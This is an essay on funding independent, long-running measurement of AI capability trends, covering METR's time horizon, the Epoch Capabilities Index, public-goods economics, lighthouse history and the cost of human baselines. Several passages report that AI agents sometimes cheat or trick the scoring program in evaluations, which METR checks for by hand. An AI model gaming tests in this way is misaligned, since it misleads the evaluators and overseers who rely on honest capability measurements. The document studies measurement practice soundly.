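# Funding independent measurement of AI capability trends

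## What a capability series is and who keeps one today

A capability series is a set of repeated, comparable measurements of what successive AI systems can do, long enough to show a trend. The measurements usually come from benchmarks, which are collections of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. AI companies publish benchmark scores with almost every new model. These scores work well enough for ranking current models against each other, but poorly for judging whether AI improved faster in the past two years than in the two before, which requires a single measure that fits models from both periods.

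Few benchmarks suit a capability series. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, explains that a test can't show which of two models is better if both score 0% or both score 100%. Models now move quickly from low scores to saturation, the point at which the best systems solve so much of the test that it no longer tells them apart. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but names the shortage of benchmarks that span enough model releases as its limiting factor.

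The organisation that runs and publishes a series (its keeper) therefore takes on work that a benchmark's author can skip. It has to keep testing new models for years under the same rules, so that a higher score reflects a better model rather than a longer time limit or easier marking. When the tasks are no longer useful and need replacing, it also has to run some models on both the old tasks and the new ones. Without that overlap, nobody could tell whether a fall from 95% on last year's test to 30% on this year's came from a harder test or a worse model.

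### METR's time horizon

The best-known series belongs to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced its unit, the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system has a stated chance, usually 50%, of completing. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. It indicates how hard the task is rather than how long the AI works, and AI agents often finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

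METR starts with the people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps of 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files probably holds a password; 97 ran from a minute to around 30 hours; and seven were research-engineering problems of about eight hours each. The human baselines, as METR calls these timed attempts, came to more than 800 and took 2,529 hours, which already hints at the cost. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. In symbols, an agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

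p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which puts *β* near 0.86. An agent with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on about 80% of attempts at 12-minute tasks and about 20% of attempts at five-hour ones.

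These time horizons average over uneven performance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the series appears, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. Across 13 models released between 2019 and 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, with signs of a faster pace from 2024.

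METR has no fixed schedule for updating the page. Its log shows 15 additions of models between 6 March 2025 and 8 May 2026, spaced from a day to about ten weeks apart. Each evaluation takes at least one or two weeks. Staff first tune the agent's tools on a small set of practice tasks, then launch six runs on every task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in all, and then check suspicious successes by hand in case the agent tricked the scoring program. METR warns that "due to our limited capacity" it may publish late or skip some releases. In August 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measurement, so the newest part of the trend line was missing some well-known models.

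The other problem in 2026 was saturation. To bracket a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks had taken human contractors eight hours or less. METR had already enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which lowered the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, though only five of the 31 longest tasks had a measured human time and the rest relied on estimates. But the next leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, measured at 12 hours, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That 13-fold range equals about fifteen months of progress at one doubling every four months, so the chart could not show whether AI progress had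 recently sped up. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR responded on 20 November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones. It puts the doubling time on the earlier chart at four months. In the new version, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models' performance on work that calls for judgement lags behind. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.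 Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Errors in the human completion times can distort the level of the time horizons without changing their growth rate. If contractors take *k* times longer than an expert who already knows the material, every horizon is *k* times too long, but the doubling time is unchanged. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), supports the argument. A systematic error in human times as large as the spread between individuals would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error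 that grows with task difficulty would change the doubling time. The doubling time could also be off if METR's stronger contractors tended to take the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

Other critics doubt that the tasks represent work outside the test. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to contrived problems and to a small, biased sample of human testers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own research work. By his adjusted estimate, AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give lengths 33 and 41 times greater. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict. This second finding is more damaging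 because it means the gap is widening, whereas a constant gap would leave the trend intact. Kwa and colleagues had found similar trends on their tidier and messier tasks, which is evidence against Naam's finding, though both groups came from a suite that a computer could mark. The series is good evidence about self-contained, checkable work but a much weaker guide to other office work, which the judgement tasks of November are a first attempt to cover.

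### The Epoch Capabilities Index and ARC Prize

Epoch AI's own series avoids dependence on any one test. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out in the *Rosetta Stone* paper. It gives every model a capability *C*, and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once under the rule

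score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to compare models that share none. In a simple example, an old benchmark and a new one both have slope 1. An early model scored 30% on the old benchmark and was never tested on the new one. A middle model scored 90% on the old benchmark and 20% on the new one. The latest model was tested only on the new benchmark and scored 60%. The formula places the middle model about 3.0 units above the early one and the latest about 1.8 units above the middle one, so the latest is about 4.8 units above the early model. With hundreds of real scores, the fit combines many such comparisons and averages out their disagreements.

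The index works because benchmark scores rise and fall together, even across seemingly unrelated subjects. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) says that the reason is unclear. There may be some general ability behind the scores, or AI companies may make sure that each release improves on everything. The scale has no natural unit, and adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Interpreting a point therefore requires comparing the index with other measures. Before METR's time horizon measure saturated, its logarithm tracked the index closely, and Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

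Epoch AI can extend the index by adding harder benchmarks, and it can use scores that other people have paid to produce, but the faults in those scores carry over into the index. Because all models and benchmarks are fitted together, each new one can also shift the older values a little, so a user who wants to check last year's claim needs last year's edition. Epoch AI does not appear to commit to an update schedule.

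ARC Prize, the third keeper, is a nonprofit foundation that sets abstract puzzles people can solve without special training. For its verified results, the foundation runs the tests itself on puzzles it does not publish, so a company cannot simply announce its own score. It posts results as it tests notable new models. As models caught up, the foundation introduced harder versions of the test. Each version has its own percentage scale, with no common scale across them, so ARC Prize is closer to a succession of well-run benchmarks than to one long series.

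### Who uses the results

Far more people follow capability series than maintain them. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR as an obscure group of 30 people whose chart has become an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to outdo each other's scores on it. The public mostly sees the results as a screenshot of a steep line. Forecasters use the chart directly. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, as Witkin notes with some dismay. Governments mainly encounter it through the International AI Safety Report, a state-backed review of the evidence, for which the chart is a key reference according to Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. The review itself has struggled to keep up with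 AI progress, as described in an October 2025 Transformer article titled *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. AI companies have a more practical use for such measurements, since many have committed to basing their safeguards on what their models can do, as Kwa and colleagues observe.

None of these readers has to pay. A published series is a public good, which means that one person's use doesn't leave less for others and that it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. Using the series while leaving others to pay for it is called free-riding.

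### Independence from payers, companies and governments

A series that moves markets also gives people reasons to pressure its keeper. An independent keeper can choose its methods and publish its results without anyone's consent. But a keeper may be independent in some parts of its work and still need consent in others, where it is open to pressure.

An organization that measures AI capabilities is independent of its funder if a disappointing result does not endanger its next grant. METR relies mainly on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. It does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies, which is a payment in kind.

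How independent an evaluator is from the company it measures depends on the access it needs. METR is fairly independent when it measures models already on sale, because its policy is to publish any estimate it can stand behind once the model is public. It is far less independent when it works inside a company. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and used it on most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been cut and which findings depended on it, but readers could not check the reasoning. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out.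 Should they be?* (2026) adds that such access is still at the company's discretion, and that critics question whether a group so reliant on Anthropic's cooperation can act as a check on it. An outsider's series on public models lacks information from inside the company, but it is much harder for the company to edit.

Independence from the government of the day means that officials cannot stop a series or hold back a release because the results embarrass them. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of METR's many donors, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income, so its exposure to government pressure looks modest. Parliament could give a keeper inside a ministry legal powers to demand access that no charity has, but the next finance minister could still cut its budget.

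## Why no single user pays for a long series

A capability series can be worth far more than it costs and still find no buyer. In 1954 the American economist Paul Samuelson set out the usual test of whether a public good is worth providing. It adds together what the good is worth to each of its users, because they all use the same thing at once. Society should keep buying more of the good until the summed benefit of one more unit equals the cost of that unit:

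b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = c

Here *bᵢ* is what user *i* gains from the extra unit and *c* is what the unit costs. If the choice is only whether to have a series at all, the condition is that the users' total benefits exceed its total cost.

Suppose that 20 users each gain $1m a year from a series that costs $8m a year. The total benefit is $20m a year, $12m more than the cost. If the users split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000 and come out $600,000 ahead. But a user paying alone would spend $8m to gain $1m. The same problem applies to small improvements. If $100,000 of extra human baselines were worth $250,000 to the whole group, a user who paid for them alone would get back $12,500.

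The keeper of the series could try to charge for access. Samuelson objected to charging even where it was feasible, because serving one more reader costs nothing. A $400,000 subscription would exclude a university group that would gain $50,000 from the series. Coase (1974), in *The Lighthouse in Economics*, thought the loss from excluding users was trivial for lighthouses, which were Samuelson's own example. British lighthouse charges came to £8.9m in 1971–72, about 0.6% of what it cost to run the ships trading with Britain, so they can't have deterred many ships. The loss would probably be larger for a capability series, because many of its readers have little money and much of its use lies in giving forecasters, officials and companies the same trend line to debate.

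### What each user would rather pay for

Real users differ from the 20 identical ones in the example, and most of them have something they would rather buy.

AI companies gain from choosing which scores to publish. Suppose a company's new model is exactly as good as a rival's on ten tests, and chance typically moves each of its scores by two points. On average, the best of the ten will show the model about three points ahead. The company can truthfully announce that score, but it would give up this freedom if it paid for a fixed series that someone else runs. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker, points out that developers also have an incentive to play down their models' risks. Companies that want to know what their models can do can test them privately. IFP's *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), a think tank's proposal for a US federal office to commission AI tests, observes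 that industry favours benchmarks that help products in the short run, and that firms may have no incentive to share the results of other tests. The company with the best model may welcome an outside series because customers trust it more than an advertisement, but it loses that reason when a competitor takes the lead.

Much of a measurement's value to an investor comes from having it first. A fund that learned that a company's next model was disappointing could sell its shares in the company at the old price before everyone else found out. The fund would therefore rather pay for a private test than for a public chart. The Wall Street investors who follow METR's time horizons already get them free, at the same time as their competitors.

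Academic careers depend on publishing something new. IFP notes that academia rewards specialised tasks that suit a paper, and running an old test for the fifth year rarely produces one. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) gives an example from facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems performed unevenly for people of different genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The work was influential, but it was a single audit. The following year NIST, the American standards agency, tested more than a hundred systems and said that it might do so again.

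Foundations come closer to applying Samuelson's test, because they can count benefits to people other than themselves. But when grants are short, funding for a long record has to be renewed repeatedly, as Charles David Keeling found with his carbon dioxide measurements at Mauna Loa. Foundations also have their own aims. In November 2023 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for tests of AI agents, and government institutes in Britain and America later used some of the resulting benchmarks on models before release. In a later call, it noted that some relevant benchmarks were already at or near saturation and asked for harder ones. The earlier call is now on hiatus and the later one has closed to new applicants. In the later call, Coefficient Giving preferred tests of specific dangerous capabilities to tests of their more general precursors. This makes sense for a funder worried about catastrophes,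 but it gives a general trend line lower priority.

Governments can tax everyone who benefits, but each government counts only the benefits within its own borders. If no country is home to more than seven of the 20 users in the example, no country gains more than $7m, and each would turn down the $8m series. Budgets are also annual, and a minister who stops funding a series this year will probably have left office before anyone misses the data. Even people who want governments to pay tend to ask for short projects. Whittlestone and Clark suggest starting with small pilots. IFP proposes a 12-month, $50m pilot, to be judged by whether it commissions five evaluations, whether leading AI companies adopt them, and whether there are early signs of progress on them. Its proposed office could also support existing benchmarks, but 12 months is too short to tell whether a long series is worth the money.

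### Why the value comes late

The reason lies in how the error of a trend shrinks. An analyst who fits a straight line to *n* measurements, each with a random error of standard deviation *σ*, gets a slope with the standard error

SE = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where *tᵢ* are the dates of the measurements and *t̄* is their average. Measurements far from the middle of the period therefore do most to fix the slope. If they are evenly spaced over a span *T*, the sum under the root is close to nT²/12, which gives

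SE ≈ σ√12 / (T√n)

(With only 12 points, this approximation is about 9% too high, but it improves with more points.) If a keeper measures at a fixed frequency, doubling *T* halves the error directly and also doubles *n*, which divides the error by a further √2. Together these cut the error by a factor of about 2.8.

In this example, the true time horizon doubles every four months. The keeper of the series measures 12 models a year, close to METR's recent rate, and a typical result lies half a doubling above or below the trend line. The ranges below extend two standard errors in each direction.

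| Length of series | Standard error of the slope (doublings a year) | Range for the doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.50 | 3.0 to 6.0 months |
| 2 years | 0.18 | 3.6 to 4.5 months |
| 4 years | 0.06 | 3.8 to 4.2 months |

After one year, the user can't tell a doubling every three months from a doubling every six, which over two years would mean a 256-fold or a 16-fold increase. Measuring for four years at a constant annual cost is four times as expensive as measuring for one, but it cuts the error to an eighth. Spending more can't achieve that precision within a single year, because the keeper would have to measure 768 models, and AI companies don't release that many worth measuring.

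This gives each funder a reason to let somebody else pay for the early years. Statisticians often measure information as 1/SE², which here grows with the cube of the span. After one year, the series holds less than 2% of the information it will hold after four, although the first funder has paid a quarter of the bill. The fourth year adds 58% of the total, but only because it extends the first three. A break in the series loses information for the same reason. Two separate two-year series with no common scale would give a standard error twice as large as one unbroken four-year series, even if the pace of progress stayed the same throughout.

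These figures assume independent errors and one steady trend, and neither assumption is safe for AI. The errors of neighbouring measurements may be related, for instance because a set of tasks suits one generation of models. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the standard error of a long series is about 1.7 times as large, though it still falls at the same rate as the span grows. The problem is worse if deviations accumulate, so that a model above the trend line raises the level of its successors too. This is plausible, since companies build new models on the methods of the old ones. In that case, doubling the span divides the standard error by only about 1.4.

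Old data become less useful for forecasting when the trend changes. Suppose that after four years the pace rises from three doublings a year to four. If the new pace is estimated from the next year's 12 models alone, its standard error is 0.5 again, as if the series had just begun. The old record still helps by fixing the level from which the new line starts. If the two lines meet and the analyst knows when the change happened, the error on the new pace falls to about 0.32. The speed-up is then nearly three standard errors, though an analyst who also has to search for the date of the change would need stronger evidence. A keeper that had started only after the change could estimate the new pace but could not tell that it had risen. Governments and forecasters particularly want to know about such changes, which can be detected only if someone paid for measurements beforehand.

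### Lighthouses and the case for private supply

People sometimes supply public goods without being taxed for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains that economists define a public good by its features, largely regardless of whether the state or a business provides it. The longest-running argument about whether private supply can suffice concerns lighthouses. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that nobody would build one for personal gain unless the state imposed a compulsory levy, because the ships that benefited could not be made to pay as they passed. Generations of students learned much the same thing from Samuelson's textbook.

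Coase found that in England and Wales, private investors petitioned the Crown for the right to build a lighthouse and charge tolls, with signatures from shipowners who said they were willing to pay. Agents then collected the tolls in port, based on the ship's size and the lights it had passed. Of the 46 lighthouses standing in 1820, private individuals had built 34. Some owners did very well, and the state paid £445,000 for one lighthouse, the Skerries, when it bought out the remaining private lights after 1836. Coase concluded that private enterprise could provide a lighthouse service, with the government only establishing and enforcing property rights.

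Coase's critics replied that the state's role was much larger than he suggested. Van Zandt (1993), in *Lessons of the Lighthouse*, found that the state gave lighthouse owners services that it did not give to ordinary businesses. Bertrand (2006), in *The Coasean analysis of lighthouse financing*, re-examined the same history and also challenged Coase's conclusion. Klein (2006), in *Was Coase Right About the Lighthouse?*, quotes Bertrand's finding that customs officers and employees of Trinity House, the chartered guild that oversaw navigation, collected the dues for both private and public lights. Klein reads Coase as showing how compulsory user fees could replace general taxes, which is far from a free market. Bogart, Alvarez-Palau and Shaw-Taylor, in *Organizations and efficiency in public services*, compared lighthouse organisations in the early 1800s and found that those under more private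 control charged higher fees and cost more to run.

A privately run lightship provides a better case for voluntary payment. *The lightship in economics* (Candela and Geloso, 2018) describes how David Avery and Robert Hamblin moored a vessel with two lanterns at the Nore, a sandbank at the mouth of the Thames, in 1731. Their royal patent covered the invention but gave them no power to make anyone pay. They took advance subscriptions from merchants and sailors and asked for fees in port, from sixpence for a small ship to eighteen pence for a large one. Candela and Geloso put potential revenue at about £675 a year and running costs at no more than £345. They blame Trinity House, which claimed the sole right to charge for lights, for stopping the pair. However, they calculated the revenue from the advertised rates, and the venture ran privately for only about two years. Its location was also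 unusually good for collecting fees, since ships that passed the light were mostly using the port of London and could pay there.

Location mattered even more once the technology improved. Conversable Economist's *An Update Concerning the Economics of Lighthouses* (2020) summarises research by Theresa Levitt, who agrees with Coase about the early lights but not about the later ones. The early lights mostly burned coal or candles, reached about five miles and marked the way into harbours, so the harbour was a convenient place to charge. Light from the Fresnel lens of the 1820s reached the horizon, which made it possible to light a whole coast, including empty stretches where passing ships might never call at a nearby port. No private owner invested in these lenses. France built its network through a government commission, and Britain's lights improved only after the state took a larger role.

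A long series of AI capability measurements is more like the lights along a coast than a single harbour light. Its users are scattered, and many have no other dealings with the organization that maintains it. That organization also has to pay for expensive new tasks whenever models become too capable for the old ones. Still, the lighthouse debate suggests some ways private supply might work for AI measurement.

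One way to fund a long series is to sell something else alongside it. The organization that runs it could publish the trend for free and charge for private testing or advice, roughly as commercial leaderboards of AI models do. At a 20% profit margin, an $8m series would have to bring in $40m of extra sales to cover its cost. Competitors can sell advice based on the same published series without sharing that cost, so the organization needs something they can't easily copy, such as a private set of tasks or a staff of experienced testers. The most likely customers for testing are the AI companies, so its income would depend partly on their goodwill. It would also have little reason to pay for improvements that its customers won't notice.

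Advance subscriptions, as at the Nore, are another way to deal with free-riders. A keeper can announce that it will start work only when pledges reach $8m. A user then has a reason to pay if it believes the work depends on its own pledge. But if 20 users would each pay up to $1m, eight of them could cover the whole cost, and every user may hope to be among the other twelve. The keeper's threat not to work without enough pledges is also more convincing before the first year than before the fifth. By then the keeper would lose staff and reputation by stopping, and it can't take back the results it has already published.

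Funding is simpler if one user values the series enough to pay for all of it. Economists call a group with such a member "privileged". If one of the 20 gained $9m a year, it would buy the $8m series for itself and the other 19 could use it free. This works only if publication doesn't destroy the buyer's gain, which rules out an investor looking for an advantage over the market. A large AI company or a large government might qualify. But such a buyer will choose the amount and kind of measurement that suit it, and will stop paying when it loses interest. Whittlestone and Clark predicted in 2021 that if governments did not build their own monitoring, the private sector would probably fund schemes that served "narrow commercial interests". Clark himself worked in the industry, at Anthropic. A single rich user can get a series started, but it has little reason to leave the keeper independent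 if it is buying the series for its own use.

Finally, reputation can motivate people who care about being known for good work. IFP remarks that a few committed individuals are enough to launch an influential benchmark, and gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions that drew a thousand contributors with a prize pool of $500,000. Reputation works best when the work brings credit soon and is cheap enough for volunteers or for staff on other salaries. A new test that every model fails gets attention at once, but it gets much less when it is run on its thirtieth model, although by then the trend is becoming useful. METR is an exception in that its fame comes from the trend itself, but it still has to turn that fame into donations to pay contractors who spend eight hours on a task.

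## What it costs to keep measuring as AI improves

Tracking AI capabilities over time involves a one-time cost for each task, to build it and measure how long people take to complete it, and a recurring cost for testing each new model. Both costs rise as AI improves, because harder tasks take people longer to finish and AI agents longer to attempt. METR's time horizon is the easiest case to follow because METR has described its procedure step by step, though without giving prices.

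### One measurement from start to finish

METR first needs access to the model. If the company hasn't released it, METR's staff set up access controls and sort out unfamiliar behaviour in the company's interface. If it is an open model that anyone can host, they look for a provider that runs it correctly and doesn't keep the data, because many of METR's tasks are private.

The next step is elicitation, which means tuning on practice tasks to get the model to perform as well as it can. Staff try different scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it) and fix failures unrelated to ability. This step needs little computing, but it is a bad place to save money. When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK's AI Security Institute, it ran five models on both. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes on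 Vivaria and 6.0 minutes on Inspect. METR thought Vivaria's scaffold had probably elicited slightly better performance from GPT-4o.

In the main test, each run continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). METR puts the total at about 1,000 runs, although six runs on each of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 would make 1,368. The runs should take about a day, but staff have to restart them when the testing software breaks or a task needs fixing.

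METR searches the records with language models and keywords to find runs in which the agent cheated, and staff look for further cases by hand. Several people review the suspicious runs and decide their scores. Staff also check that the model had enough tokens to perform as well as it could. A measurement takes a week or two, and most of that time is spent on human work around the runs.

Three people working full-time on a measurement for two weeks at $150 an hour would cost $36,000 in labour. The number of people is an assumption. The wage is what METR assumed for skilled work in a study of AI research costs, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Over a 2,000-hour year it comes to $300,000, the bottom of the range that Mechanize, a San Francisco company, offered software engineers in an advertisement carried in Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*.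 One advertisement is weak evidence about pay at a nonprofit, but it shows what engineers who maintain a measurement might earn elsewhere.

### Computing costs

The cost of computing depends mostly on how long the agents work. At an average of $10 a run, 1,368 runs would cost about $14,000, and at $100 a run, about $137,000. The cost of a single run can be far from the average, because some tasks are one-step questions and others are research problems on which an agent may work for days and run its own experiments.

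METR's study of research costs gives an idea of the upper end of what measurement can cost. According to The Decoder, METR let each AI agent spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and other operating costs in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Epoch AI's FrontierMath attempts on Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, cost over $220,000.

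AI companies' use of their own agents suggests that these bills will grow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values the median researcher's daily use of the company's models at $2,400 in October 2026, up 62% from September, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. Both figures are based on the prices outside customers pay. They cover researchers' ordinary work, and each researcher may have had several agents running at once, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of a test.

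If one run on a long task cost $2,400, six runs on each of 30 long tasks would cost $432,000 for each new model. METR doesn't pay the whole price because it gets free model use, but a keeper that declined such gifts would have to. Computing for long tasks could therefore cost far more than the staff who supervise it.

### Building tasks and timing people

Someone has to write each task's instructions, prepare its files and tools, write the program that scores it, and test the result. The work continues after the task enters the suite. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and revised the definition or human completion time of 53 others, so 40% of the suite needed changes less than a year after METR published its first results. The usual problems were confusing instructions, scoring errors and opportunities to cheat.

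Skipping this work artificially limits how high models can score. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a once-popular test of general knowledge in which about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A model can't score much above 93% on it without cheating, however much it knows.

If an engineer needs 80 hours to build, test and later repair each long task, 30 tasks cost $360,000 at $150 an hour. The 80 hours is a guess, and a task that imitates a month of real work could easily take longer to build and maintain.

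The costs of human baselines are better documented. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. The baselines behind Kwa and colleagues' original results took 2,529 hours, with an average attempt lasting only about three hours. They would have cost about $126,000 at $50 an hour, or about $379,000 at $150 an hour.

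The cost of timing people on a new set of tasks is

cost = tasks × baselines per task × hours per baseline × hourly wage

For a set of week-long tasks, it might be

30 × 3 × 40 × $150 = $540,000

All four inputs are assumptions. Thirty tasks is close to the 31 in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more. Three baselines per task give some idea of how much people differ, and 40 hours is one working week. The wage is again the $150 from METR's cost study, which is three times the minimum that METR pays its contractors. The table below shows both wages.

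| Task length | Cost at $50 an hour | Cost at $150 an hour | Working time for one baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 hours | $180,000 | $540,000 | 1 week |
| 160 hours | $720,000 | $2.16m | 4 weeks |
| 640 hours | $2.88m | $8.64m | 16 weeks |

Each row is two doublings beyond the one before. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the cost of a new task set will quadruple every eight months for an organization that wants its tasks to keep up with the models. The formula also assumes that every attempt succeeds. METR takes its task lengths from successful attempts, but it presumably also has to pay people who fail. If a third of attempts fail, three successes require an average of 4.5 attempts, and the $540,000 becomes $810,000.

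The 160-hour row is already relevant. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours would still complete about 23% of 160-hour tasks if its success fell with task length as in METR's first results. METR therefore needs tasks of that length, and some longer ones, to measure such a model.

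So far METR has mostly avoided this expense by estimating how long tasks take humans. Its first suite had far fewer long tasks than Time Horizon 1.1, but even there, only six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times.

The November 2026 suite also appears to rely at least partly on estimates. Newsroom America describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the originals, and Kinniment and colleagues discuss difficulty estimation and baselining together in an appendix. The cost depends heavily on how many tasks are timed rather than estimated. If METR had timed three people on each of 30 week-long tasks and paid them its minimum wage, it would have spent $180,000 on their attempts, while an expert might estimate the length of all 30 in a few days.

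### The limit that money does not remove

A 640-hour baseline takes one person 16 working weeks, or about 3.7 months. The time horizon has recently doubled in roughly the same period, so by the time the contractor finishes, the best models may be able to do tasks twice as long as they could at the start.

Hiring more people doesn't shorten the wait. Three contractors can produce three baselines in 16 weeks, but they can't produce one in five weeks by splitting the task. METR counts a task as long only if it is a coherent piece of work that people can't easily split up. By its definition, 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Similarly, 640 hours of work that a team could divide up and finish in a week wouldn't count as a 640-hour task.

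Finding people for this work is also hard. Lee doubts that METR could persuade many experienced programmers to take on tasks lasting several weeks, since they might have to leave their jobs. Some who start will drop out. If 3% of the remaining contractors quit each week, about 61% will be left after 16 weeks, and the keeper will have paid for many hours that produced no completed baseline.

AI itself makes recruitment harder. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a trial of how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up. METR now considers this trial design unreliable. Human baselines have a similar problem, because if a contractor lets an AI model do half the task, the recorded time no longer measures how long a person takes. It is also a lot to ask a programmer to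 work for four months without tools that colleagues use every day.

Starting early helps for a while. Suppose a keeper begins timing people on 640-hour tasks when the best model has a time horizon of 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the keeper has 16 months before it reaches 640 hours. But after a little more than two further doublings, the tasks would take people about 2,800 hours, and a single baseline would use up the same 16-month head start, leaving no time for recruitment or repairs. The keeper would also have to choose the tasks long before knowing which ones would separate the models. Eventually, it will have to estimate human times or measure something else.

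### Replacing baselines with expert estimates

Expert estimates save the most money. At $150 an hour, three baselines on a 40-hour task cost $18,000, while paying an expert to spend two hours estimating the task's length costs $300.

Random errors in estimates of human task times have a limited effect. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened METR's confidence intervals for time horizons by 14%. Losing about 23% of the tasks would widen them by roughly the same amount, if errors are independent across tasks. It is reasonable to accept this loss of precision to avoid most of the baselines.

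Systematic errors are more serious, especially because keepers use estimates mainly for long tasks. Suppose the true horizon grows from 10 to 40 hours in eight months, doubling every four months. The keeper has correctly measured the 10-hour tasks by timing people, but it relies on experts for the 40-hour tasks, and they estimate 80 hours. The measured horizon would then rise from 10 to 80 hours, doubling every 2.7 months, so the switch from timing to estimating would look like an acceleration in AI.

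A keeper can guard against this by timing people on a few of the tasks and comparing the results with the estimates. Five 40-hour tasks with three baselines each would cost $90,000, compared with $540,000 for all 30. If the experts are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction on any one task, five timed tasks would measure their average bias to within a factor of about 1.4. At one doubling every four months, that uncertainty still equals nearly two months of progress. The keeper also needs to choose the five at random, because timing only the tasks that contractors are happy to accept would reveal little about the others.

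Researchers can also save money by using records of work already done. Instead of paying people to repeat two years of improvements in the NanoGPT contest, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody had timed the original work, and METR called the result very uncertain. A record of successful improvements would also leave out failed ideas, which took most of the contributors' time.

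### Using fewer runs and fewer tasks

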